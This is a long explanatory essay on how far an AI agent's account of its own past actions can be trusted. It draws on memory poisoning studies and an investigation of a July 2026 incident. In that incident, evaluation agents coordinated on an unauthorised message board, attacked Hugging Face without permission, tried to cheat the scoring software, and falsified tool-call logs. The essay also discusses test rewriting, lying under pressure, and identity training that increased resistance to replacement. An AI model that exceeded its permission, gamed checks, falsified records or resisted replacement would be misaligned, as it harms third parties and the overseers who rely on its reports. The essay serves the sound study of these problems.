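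The later copies acted on these notes. Gemini left a critical piece of information out of its answers to unrelated questions 93 per cent of the time when the article had contained the planted line, and 21 per cent of the time when it had not. DeepSeek's rate rose from 7 to 84 per cent with the planted line. A model had written each note and named the user as the source of the preference, so a later copy had no sign that the preference came from a web page.

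Cahyono studied notes about users, but an agent's notes about its own work could go wrong in the same way. A copy that repaired one invoice properly might write "I fix the code and leave the tests alone", and a later copy might rely on that note to deny a test rewrite that happened in a different run.

### Finding the right note

An accurate note helps only if the software finds it. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory systems on questions about long conversations, such as when something happened and who was there. Some conversations were synthetic and others came from real people. A judge model scored the answers out of 100.

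| What the answering model received | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes found by Mem0 | 49.7 | 14.3 |
| Notes found by Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 |
| Passages found by HippoRAG 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Notes found by REMem | 77.5 | 65.3 |
| The whole history | 76.7 | 65.1 |
| Only the messages needed | 81.0 | not tested |

REMem, Shu and colleagues' own system, stores dated summaries of events along with separate facts, and can search them several times before answering. Shu and colleagues ran the open-source versions of Mem0 and Graphiti, so the commercial versions might do better. Even when the model received exactly the messages it needed, it scored only 81, so better searching would not remove all the errors.

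For the billing agent, search errors add to omissions in the notes. Suppose again that it rewrites the test in 30 of 100 runs and the notes mention 24 of those rewrites. If the search finds the relevant note three quarters of the time, a later copy sees evidence of 18. A copy that answers "No" whenever it finds nothing will be wrong in 12 of 82 cases, or about 15 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if the search found every note. It would be more accurate to say that it found no mention of a rewrite. Shu and colleagues report that REMem was more reliable than the other systems at refusing questions when the history did not contain the answer.

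### A companion's account of its own memory

An agent that reads its memory file usually sees only the entries that remain. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) shows how much an agent's account of itself can differ from what its software did as a result. Ikeda and Ishikawa built a companion chatbot called Lita and ran it for about a month on the Slack workspace of nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about its users, observations about their habits, and a first-person narrative of how it was changing.

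Claude Opus 4.6 condensed the narrative into a self-portrait and seven statements, which Ikeda revised and the participants rated. Only one of the nine participants agreed with the statement that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations with everyone. They rated its memory more favourably, giving "remembered what we talked about before" an average of 67 per cent of the scale and "understood my interests" 50 per cent.

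Ikeda and Ishikawa then compared these claims with the logs and the source code. Lita had saved 253 facts and kept all of them. It was also supposed to merge similar observations and raise its confidence in those that recurred, but in 402 observations about users and 184 narrative entries it never did either. The software would merge two entries only if they shared at least three words, and it used spaces to identify words. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as one word and no two could match.

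Because confidence never changed, the software deleted the oldest entries whenever the store was full. It discarded 73.6 per cent of the observations about users, including 49 of the 61 about the person who talked to Lita most.

Ikeda and Ishikawa classify each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The logs support Lita's recall of past conversations. They contradict the idea that its understanding of users or its growth came from the designed process of accumulation, but whether Lita understood or changed in some other way remains unresolved. Lita could not tell the difference because its prompt included a selection of stored entries but no history of what the software had merged or deleted.

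This was one system with nine users, and the fault in the merging test was specific to that system. The statements that participants rated were also a condensed version of Lita's narrative. Ikeda and Ishikawa note that the claim about growth was a generalization from 33 separate entries, each about a small change. So the participants were judging a summary of a record, written by a different model.

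### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the logs. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. The researchers found that about 95 per cent of the agents were instances of an internal research model and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

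Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and were looking for a way to trick the scoring software. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to find information about that software.

A participant had its own commands and their results in its context, so it could report them as directly as the billing agent can report an edit it has just made. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. An agent with that reasoning in its context could report both what it did and that it lacked permission.

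Agents could also lose access to their own actions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and Wijk and colleagues analysed them one context window at a time, so an agent late in its run had probably lost the text of its early steps. Sometimes an agent's computing environment reset, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. It could learn what it had done in the lost period only by reading the board, as any other reader would.

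The names on those messages were weak evidence of who sent them, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent told another that it had accidentally posted under the other's name and triggered a response. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature shows that a message came from whoever posted the key, but not that its contents are true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

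Agents also relied on each other's conclusions. The agent that started the board sent a file of its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. After reading the file, the newcomer decided it didn't need to inspect a piece of source code because its predecessor already had. This saved time, but any mistake in the earlier inspection would have passed to the newcomer unnoticed.

The founder of the board wrote that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realising how far its own messages had inspired them. Its context included the first message it posted, but not the reasoning of the agents that found that message. An agent can therefore have a full record of its action and still be wrong about the effects.

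The agents all concluded from a published paper about the evaluation that a scoring model would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. The paper described the evaluation in general, but the agents needed to know how OpenAI had configured this run.

### An agent that read the messages, and one that never saw them

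Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that read messages about the attack and inferred from them that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account. It called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Its own context showed what it had done, so it could truthfully say that it had not taken part. It could also report what others claimed to have done, but to confirm those claims directly, it would have had to join the attack by trying the stolen access itself.

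Such a reader might know more about the attack as a whole than a participant working on one narrow part of it. But there were few such readers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. Many of the roughly 500 board users that never took part had therefore probably stopped running before it started.

A fresh copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, started the next day without tools or logs, would have had the same weights as some of the attackers but no information about the attack. The weights could not contain news of it, because the model finished training before taking part. The copy could correctly say that its context showed no attack, but it would have no evidence about what other copies had done. Whether their acts count as its own is a separate question. The thousands of agents in the evaluation that never found the board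 also had no evidence about what the others had done.

With a search tool, the fresh copy could read the published report and might learn more about the attack than most participants knew. It would still need to know that it was GPT-5.6 Sol to connect the report with itself, and it would typically learn that from its system prompt or its training. Nobody can ask the internal model the question. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

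### What GPT-5.6 Sol made of the logs

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used roughly $400,000 in API credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They had the same weights as about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, but they learned about the attack from text, as any other reader would.

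Shared weights might still help a model interpret that text. Agents on the board often understood messages that looked too terse to follow, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Any such advantage was limited in the investigation. According to The Indian Express, Wijk said the attackers' code words, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", often caused errors in the AI analysis.

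Wijk also called the analysis "very credulous" and said the attackers' reasoning often swayed it. In one example from the report, an attacker submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as temporary diagnostics. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

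Other mistakes look more like carelessness. One Sol agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say better prompts could have reduced many of the problems.

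It isn't clear whether Sol was credulous because some of the attackers were copies of it. Most of the attackers were instances of a different model, and an unrelated model might adopt the viewpoint of a transcript just as readily. The investigators could have tested this by giving the same transcripts to another company's model and having people check a sample of both analyses.

Wijk and colleagues also considered whether Sol had lied to them. Instances of Sol had cooperated in activity they recognised as unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made the copies doing the analysis more likely to think of colluding. The investigators did not notice Sol lying but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred." Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change. A Sol agent with a transcript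 in its context could see what the attacker did, so missing information would not excuse a misleading summary of it.

The logs were also incomplete, and the investigators estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified tool calls, so that the log showed a false result or a command that had not run. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, and they saw no sign that an agent had removed earlier entries, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. A log is usually better evidence than an agent's notes because the agent doesn't write it, but that advantage shrinks if the agent can change what the software records.

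### Reports in later training data

A model trained after August 2026 may learn about the attack from published accounts, as it learns about other news. Its knowledge would then have the same limits as those accounts. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to events up to 13 July, although its own systems remained compromised after that date, and allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning.

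A report can also include only what its investigators had found by the time they wrote it. On their second visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. They discovered the falsified tool calls only on their third visit, in mid-August. If they had published the draft from their second visit, a model trained on it could have described the attack at length without indicating that some of the logs were false.

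News coverage simplifies the story further. The Indian Express writes that the agents worked out how to cover up evidence of their actions, a stronger claim than Wijk and colleagues make, since they describe small tests. Mother Jones opens with 1,200 agents working together to cheat, but about 700 took part in the attack itself. A model trained on several such accounts might merge them and state that 1,200 agents hacked Hugging Face and erased the evidence. It would be unlikely to notice the mistake without looking up the sources.

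A model that has learned the facts correctly may still not apply them when a user asks, "Did you hack Hugging Face?" The accounts refer to "OpenAI agents" or GPT-5.6 Sol in the third person, so the model has to connect "you" with one of those names. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with reversed facts suggest that a model may fail to recall something it has learned when a question takes an unfamiliar form. A later OpenAI model might therefore deny involvement because it never makes the connection. It might also say yes because it has learned that OpenAI's agents did it, although its own weights didn't exist in July. A user can find out more by asking separately which model it is, what it knows about the incident, and whether it is relying on its training or on a document it can cite.

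## Whether another instance's action is the model's own

Even a model that knows which "OpenAI agents" attacked Hugging Face has to decide whether "you" in a question includes them. The same problem arises when one copy of the billing agent rewrites the invoice test while another tidies postcodes. A developer asks the second copy whether it changed the test, and it answers, "I did not do that." The answer is true if "I" means the running copy, but false if it means the weights, which both copies share.

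Developers have mostly left open whether another instance's action is the model's own. Hao and Ho (2026) report in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that OpenAI's published rules for its models define the assistant only as the participant the user interacts with. Anthropic's equivalent describes Claude as a character that a neural network produces, but doesn't settle how the character and the network are related.

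Hao and Ho asked five open models whether another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences was the model itself. The models said yes less than 1 per cent of the time. Hao and Ho then fine-tuned versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I". Versions taught that "I" meant their weights said yes 70 per cent of the time, while versions taught that it meant one running process never did. Training can evidently change what a model counts as itself, but the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the questions were forced choices in invented scenarios and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

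### What "I" could refer to

The argument for identifying the model with its weights is that they produced the edit and could produce it again in any other copy, so a developer who wants to prevent that has to change them. *The Pando Problem*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, calls identifying the model with its weights probably the most common way of thinking about AI individuality in AI safety. The title refers to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that share one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, so whether Pando counts as one organism or thousands depends on why one is asking.

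The philosopher David Chalmers denies that people who talk to a language model are talking to its weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his three reasons: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. These reasons count against treating the weights as a mind, but they have less force against attributing actions to the weights, since an engineer can blame a car's design for a crash even though a design is abstract and cannot itself be driven.

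Retraining is a further problem for this reading. Under the definition Hao and Ho used, changing the weights creates a different individual. Cursor retrains its Composer model about every five hours, so by the afternoon Composer could truthfully deny having done the morning's work. Letting "I" refer to all versions of a model avoids this, but it makes a new version responsible for conduct that training may have removed.

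Counting only the running instance's actions as the model's own fits better with what a model can know. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes each conversation as hidden from all the others. Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the transcript connects an instance's steps, because the model stores its intermediate numbers and uses them to compute later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 uses 64,000 of these connections (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. These connections can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

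Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, thinks that the connection between a model's successive steps is too thin for any lasting individual to exist. The numbers stored from one step to the next are a good reply, but when a conversation moves to another server, the system often discards them and rebuilds them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin allow that each server might then host a new instance, or that one instance might continue with its states reconstructed. Treating each instance as a separate individual has a greater weakness for questions about conduct. Every new conversation would start with a clean record, so a company could start one and have its model truthfully deny any earlier action.

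In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to identify what we talk to with the conversation and its memory, which he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition that one instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context, and that a thread is a series of such successors. This fits how people use chatbots, because a product can switch models partway through a conversation without the user feeling that someone new has joined. Chalmers compares threads to the separate work and home selves of a person in the television series *Severance*. On his account, the home self could truthfully deny having done what the work self did, although they share a body.

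Beckmann and Butlin object that a change of model breaks the connection. The new model can't use the old one's stored numbers, so it rereads the transcript and computes its own, which may include a different plan for the end of the line. If one model rewrites the invoice test and the software sends the developer's question to another, the answer "Yes, I changed it" is true of the thread but false of the weights that produced it. Congdon imagines alternating two models token by token. He expects the text would still be coherent, though he hasn't tried it, and doubts that a thread could then be tied to any particular model.

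"I" could also refer to the character the model presents. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. It has not chosen one, so if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits the same clues. A user who addresses Claude by name is presumably speaking to the character, and some characters are fairly stable. Beckmann and Butlin review experiments in which researchers could identify the helpful assistant and an "evil" alternative in a model's internal numbers. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch's view that characters exist only in the user's mind.

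A character can disown any action that doesn't suit it. Kulveit imagines one set of weights that supports both the helpful Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. If Fraud rewrites the test, Claude can truthfully deny doing it, but the developer still has a bad test. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the system can affect the world, for example by sending email.

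There may be no single correct reading. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, writes of a "radically fractured form of selfhood", and Beckmann and Butlin credit him with suggesting that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. A questioner can still get a useful answer by choosing a reading.

### One episode in a thousand

The choice makes the most difference for rare acts. Suppose a coding agent deletes a backup without permission in one episode in a thousand. A copy that denies deleting the backup in one particular episode, picked at random, will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, even if it has no information about the episode. For N independent episodes, the chance that at least one includes a deletion is

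$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

Over 10,000 episodes, the probability of at least one deletion is about 99.995 per cent, and the expected number of deletions is ten. The same sentence can therefore be almost certainly true or almost certainly false, depending on how many episodes "I" covers.

| What "I" covers | Episodes | Chance that "I did not do that" is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One instance | 1 | 99.9% |
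| One project whose sessions share a memory file | 50 | 95.1% |
| All copies in a small trial | 693 | 50.0% |
| All copies in a large deployment | 10,000 | 0.005% |

The second row applies Chalmers's idea of a thread loosely, because a memory file passes on only part of each conversation. The character has no row because its number of deletions depends on whether the model was presenting that character when it deleted the backups. If users had talked the model into another role before all the deletions, the character's denial would be true however many deletions there were.

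Ten thousand separate denials, one for each episode, would include about 9,990 true ones and still not show that the model leaves backups alone.

The calculation assumes that the episodes don't influence each other or share a hidden cause. If they came in 100 batches of 100, and all the episodes in a batch had the same outcome, the expected number of deletions would still be ten, but the chance of any deletion would be only 9.5 per cent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were far from independent, since they recruited one another through a message board.

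The 99.9 per cent figure also applies only to episodes chosen at random. If monitoring software flags 90 per cent of the episodes with a deletion and 1 per cent of those without, about 8 per cent of the flagged episodes include a deletion. A copy that always answers no is then right about only 92 per cent of the flagged episodes.

### Two copies with the same past

Suppose the billing agent rewrites the invoice test, and the developer then duplicates the conversation so that two instances continue from the same transcript. The edit appears in each instance's context as its own earlier turn. The developer asks each instance whether it changed the test.

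If "I" means the running process, at most one of the two copies made the edit, and neither did if both are new processes. If "I" means the thread, both can truthfully say they made it, because both are successors of the instance that did. Both can also truthfully say so if "I" means the weights. There was only one edit, so an investigator who counted each yes as a separate edit would get the wrong total.

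Philosophers have argued about similar cases involving people. *Never forget where you came from*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Derek Parfit, contrasts personal identity, which either holds or doesn't, with Relation R, Parfit's term for psychological connections such as shared memory, which can hold by degrees. Two people can't both be identical to one earlier person without being identical to each other, but both can be connected to that person by Relation R. The two billing agents are equally connected to the edit, and each can report it accurately without settling which of them is the original.

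This changes once the two copies act separately. If one later deletes a file, the other has no access to that action, and its denial that it deleted the file is true on both the instance and the thread readings. Anyone asking about the conversation therefore has to specify whether they mean before or after the split.

### A blackout

A man drinks heavily one evening, and a security camera records him breaking a window. If he later says he didn't break it, he is wrong, even if he remembers nothing of the evening. Few people would accept his lost memory as proof that somebody else did it.

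The billing case is a problem for any view that memory alone determines whose act it was. Chalmers describes the link between successive instances as roughly a memory relation. If a summary of the billing session leaves out the edit, the next instance won't remember it. Either the edit still belongs to the same thread of instances, and remembering it isn't necessary, or shortening the context has produced a different agent. The first answer seems better, since otherwise a bad summary would be enough to clear the agent of responsibility.

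The man can learn what he did from the recording. Kulveit makes a similar comparison with a person with amnesia who reconstructs a life story from evidence and what others tell them. A copy that reads yesterday's log is in much the same position, with two differences. The man knows that he can't remember several hours, whereas a fresh copy may have no sign of an earlier run. He also has only one body, so the recording settles who broke the window. The log can show which weights produced the edit, but not whether a new copy should call that edit its own.

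### A colleague's promise

An employee truthfully tells a customer that she knows nothing about a discount, but a colleague promised it in an email that is in the firm's files. She could also truthfully say "I didn't promise you a discount", but "We didn't promise you a discount" would be false, because her colleague made the promise for the firm. If she means to speak for the firm, she should check the files before she answers.

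An instance that answers for every copy of its model is in her position. If it can search the logs, a flat denial on behalf of all copies is careless in the same way hers would be.

The comparison with employees fails in one respect, because an employee who hears that a colleague made a reckless promise learns little about whether she would make one herself, while an instance that learns another copy rewrote a test has evidence about a tendency they share. So "that was a different instance" may be true but still a poor reason to trust this one.

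### Responsibility without knowledge

People hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not those of others, and Beckmann and Butlin note that people may want to extend this practice to AI. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, puts the question "Which AI Did It?" before any question of accountability. Identifying the AI can be hard because AI systems can copy, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models.

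Investigators can attribute an act to a model from logs that show which version ran and with what instructions and tools, even if the instance they are questioning knows nothing about the act. A fresh copy of the billing agent can't know about yesterday's edit, but the same weights produced it, which gives the developer a reason to retrain them. Conversely, the Sol agents that analysed the Hugging Face transcripts learned a great deal about attacks that a different model had mostly carried out.

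How much blame an act deserves can still depend on what the acting instance knew at the time. An agent that recognised it lacked permission and went ahead deserves more blame than one whose instructions were unclear. What a later copy knows does not affect that blame, but it does matter when judging whether the later copy's answer about the act is honest.

### Saying who "you" are

A developer could try to remove the ambiguity by training the model to use "I" in one fixed sense, but Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that this would have side effects. Although the training dialogues contained no preferences or goals, the versions that learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. They also approved making a purposeless extra copy of their own deployment in 53 per cent of answers, compared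 with 15 per cent for the original models.

Putting the definition in the question is easier and safer. For the billing agent, "Did you change the tests?" could become "Did any instance of this model version change an expected value in the invoice tests between Monday and Wednesday?" The new wording specifies whose actions count, the act and the period, so the developer can check the answer against the logs. The developer should also say whether the model may search those logs, and ask whether its answer is based on the conversation, a record or a general estimate. A fresh copy without tools could then reply that its context shows no such edit and that it has no information about other instances. If it said "No", it would be making a claim about every run in those three days without having seen any of them.

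## When an untrue denial is a lie

A fresh copy of the billing agent that answers "No" about a run it cannot see will sometimes be wrong, since the agent rewrites the invoice test in 30 per cent of its runs. A developer who finds the rewrite in the version history may well call that answer a lie. The case for rejecting that word is a short argument:

1. To lie is to say something that one believes to be false.
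2. A model with no access to an act has no basis for believing that the act occurred.
3. So if such a model denies the act, and the denial is untrue, the model is not lying.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because it also requires that a model never believes something without a basis. People often do, and nothing in how a language model works rules it out.

### Definitions of lying

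The first premise comes from the traditional definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), this is the most widely accepted definition, though philosophers have never agreed on a single one. It has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

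A lie in this sense can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is staying with cousins. The guards then find the comrade in the cemetery. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, but some philosophers disagree because they also require a lie to be false.

Others want a broader definition. Thomas Carson counts a statement as a lie if the speaker merely doesn't believe it, or thinks it probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie if they assert something without qualification when they have no view on whether it is true.

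Suppose a copy of the billing agent answers "No" and wants the developer to believe it. Whether it lies depends on its belief and on the definition:

| What the copy believes | What the agent did | Traditional definition | Traditional, and the statement must be false | Traditional, widened to speakers with no view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It left the test alone | Rewrote the test | Not a lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
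| Nothing either way | Rewrote the test | Not a lie | Not a lie | Lie |
| It rewrote the test | Rewrote the test | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| It rewrote the test | Repaired the code | Lie | Not a lie | Lie |

The second row matters most here because a fresh copy without a log may well have no view. If Shiffrin is right, the first premise is false and the argument fails for the cases it was meant to cover.

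A practical reason to keep the traditional definition when questioning a model is that it distinguishes a model that is hiding the truth from one that doesn't have it, while Shiffrin's definition counts both as lying. A developer may be able to get the truth out of a model that is hiding it by asking differently or removing whatever made it hide the truth, but no amount of questioning will work if the model doesn't have the truth.

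*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems state, goes further and drops belief from the definition, because it is unclear whether current systems have beliefs. It defines an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little selection for truth. If training had rewarded the billing agent for denying misconduct regardless of the facts, a fresh copy's untrue denial could be a lie in this sense. The paper acknowledges that people don't use the word this way about each other. With this definition, investigators could look at how a model was trained instead of guessing at its beliefs. But it too doesn't distinguish an agent that can see the edit from one that can't.

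### Evidence of what a model believes

The traditional definition is only useful if there is some way to tell what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed one in order to train lie detectors that read a model's internal numbers. They left out the intention to deceive, which is hard to establish, and looked for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing them false. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if

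$$\exists\, s \in \mathcal{S}:\ \text{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of statements in model M's reply, and C is everything that comes before the reply, including any written reasoning. The formula means that, in that context, the model believes at least one of its statements is false. Like the traditional definition, it doesn't require the statement to actually be false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ascribe a belief to a model if it meets any one of three criteria.

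| Criterion | What it requires | How the billing agent could meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence in context | The context clearly shows that the statement is true | The context contains the tool call that replaced 10.13 with 10.12 |
| Answer without pressure | The model affirms the statement once a minimal change to the context removes a reason to deny it | It denies the edit under a threat of replacement but admits it when the threat is gone |
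| Belief instilled by training | The model could not have done so well on its training material without taking the statement to be true | It has learned to answer questions about reports that name it as the author of the edit |

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a knowing falsehood *contextual* when it meets the first criterion, in which case anyone with the transcript can identify it. They call all other knowing falsehoods *introspective*. Readers cannot identify these from the transcript alone, because the same denial may be a lie from one model and honest from another.

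One test of introspective falsehoods used multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then added a hint, an answer key that gave a different answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as contrary to the model's belief. But an answer key is also evidence, so a model may sometimes have switched because it believed the key.

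Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a stricter version of the second criterion in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure. They first gave a model a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact three times without the pressure, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agreed, they treated the shared answer as the model's belief, and counted the statement made under pressure as a lie if it differed from that belief. If the answers disagreed or showed that the model didn't know, they recorded "no belief" and did not count a lie.

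Under this rule, the fresh copy would rarely count as lying. If its answers vary between "No", "I can't tell" and "Probably not", it has no belief that its denial could contradict. If it always answers "No", its denial matches its belief, and MASK would record an honest mistake if the agent had rewritten the test.

The rule works less well for a model that has the edit in its context. Such a model could avoid being counted as lying by answering inconsistently when it isn't under pressure. MASK's honesty score is the share of all examples in which the model doesn't lie, so models with fewer stable beliefs have an advantage. A model that gives the same false denial in answer to every question would also be counted as honest.

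Another approach is to change the facts and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues gave models a short text and a question about it, then altered the text. A model whose answers follow the text is honest. A model that contradicts both versions must be using the text to choose its false answers, which they call lying. If a model's answer stays the same, its belief is "unidentifiable from behavior".

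Most lies about conduct fall into that last group. A guilty agent that lies and an innocent one that tells the truth will both answer "No". Hofstätter and colleagues handle such cases by giving the model a choice that depends on what it believes. The developer could ask the billing agent to undo any edit that went beyond the rounding code. If the agent denies changing the test and then changes 10.12 back to 10.13, its denial was probably a lie. This method doesn't work on a fresh copy without the log or the files, because the copy can't work out what to undo.

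Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a prompt that seems only to make a model lie can change what the model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it claimed to be Qwen. Judged by Gemini's usual answer, this was a lie, but they think the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas after a MASK scenario it almost always returned to its real identity when told it could stop role-playing. A system prompt stating that "this agent never modifies tests" might also change what a fresh copy of the billing agent believes, and its untrue denial would then be a mistake.

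They also point out that training can produce a false answer without any belief behind it. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets it outside. An agent trained to answer "No" to every question about misconduct could likewise be giving a learned response.

Even the first criterion can go wrong, because it assumes the model has read its context correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their method relies on a competent model. The small models in the word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues often misattributed words that were probably still in their context, and those errors would count as knowing falsehoods under this criterion. Evidence in the context is therefore a reason to presume that the model knew, and the model's answers to neutral questions can strengthen or weaken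 that presumption.

### Belief without access

We can use these criteria to test the second premise against cases where a model believes it did something but has no access to the act.

Suppose an incident report blames the billing agent for a rewrite that a colleague made. A fresh copy of the agent reads the report and believes it, but still denies making the rewrite. On the traditional definition the copy lies, as Sartre's prisoner did. But its denial is true, so the case doesn't affect the conclusion, which is about untrue denials.

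A bluff is a counterexample. A developer who has lost the logs might tell every fresh copy, "We have proof that you rewrote the invoice test yesterday." The developer would write this whatever had happened, so the message gives the copy no information about the run. But the copy may believe it. If the copy then answers "No", intending to be believed, it is lying, and in the 30 runs out of 100 where the agent did rewrite the test, the denial is also untrue.

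Knowing its own tendencies could have a similar effect. Suppose training has produced a version that rewrites the test in 90 per cent of runs, and a fresh copy knows this figure. It can't see what happened yesterday, but it has good reason to think it probably rewrote the test. A flat "No" would be a lie on Carson's definition. Whether it would also be a lie on the traditional definition depends on how confident a speaker has to be to count as believing something. This problem doesn't arise for the ordinary agent, which rewrites the test in 30 per cent of runs, because the same reasoning supports "probably not".

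A copy can also intend to deceive without believing anything about the act. Suppose a user instructs a fresh copy to deny any misconduct, and the developer then asks about the invoice test. The copy answers "No" to mislead the developer, but has no belief about whether the answer is true. A developer would want to know about this attempt to deceive, but it is not a lie under the traditional definition, because the copy does not believe its answer is false.

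For this reason, a measure of lying has to be limited to questions that a model can answer. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's probability of lying as how often it answers wrongly when it knows the truth and has a reason to mislead. Without that limit, a fresh copy told to lie about yesterday's run might always answer "Yes" and be wrong in 70 per cent of runs. The measure would count those wrong answers as lies, though the copy knew nothing about any of the runs.

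A model can have access to a record of what it did and still hold a false belief about it, as when it misreads its own transcript. Whether an untrue denial is a lie therefore depends on what the model believes, and access matters because it is usually the best evidence of that belief.

### Missing records and unusable traces

An agent could also arrange for its later denials to be sincere. Suppose the billing agent itself wrote the summary "Fixed rounding problem in invoices; all tests pass." An instance that continues from that summary may sincerely deny having touched the tests. This denial isn't a lie, but the summary may contain one, because the instance that wrote it had the edit and the two failed repairs in its context.

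If the summary had contained only "All tests pass", it would have been true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a statement a *palter*. In its example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She had a date with Valentino the night before, but she replies only that he has been ill for a fortnight, which is true.

*Truthful AI* anticipates this problem, suggesting that AI systems might remain technically honest by changing their own beliefs to match a falsehood before stating it. It also compares a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. People might say the company lied even though the spokesperson didn't.

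Most omissions from a summary are innocent, since a summary has to leave out nearly everything. Written reasoning such as "leave the test edit out" would be strong evidence of intent. Without such evidence, investigators could compare many of the agent's summaries. If the agent regularly mentions its small edits to code but omits equally small edits to tests, forgetfulness is a poor explanation.

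A model trained on the billing run may retain information about it in its weights that an ordinary question doesn't bring out. The third criterion of Hollinsworth and colleagues is hard to meet here. The model only had to make the tests pass to earn the reward, so its success in training doesn't show that it believes it once made a particular edit. Even training a model to pursue a goal may not be enough, since Hollinsworth and colleagues found signs that one such model did not necessarily believe it had the goal.

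A person who can't recall a name isn't lying when they say so, even if they would recognise it at once. The same should apply to a model that denies a past action because it can't use the information about it in its weights. If a later prompt brings out that information and the model still denies the action, this excuse no longer applies.

### A flat denial without evidence

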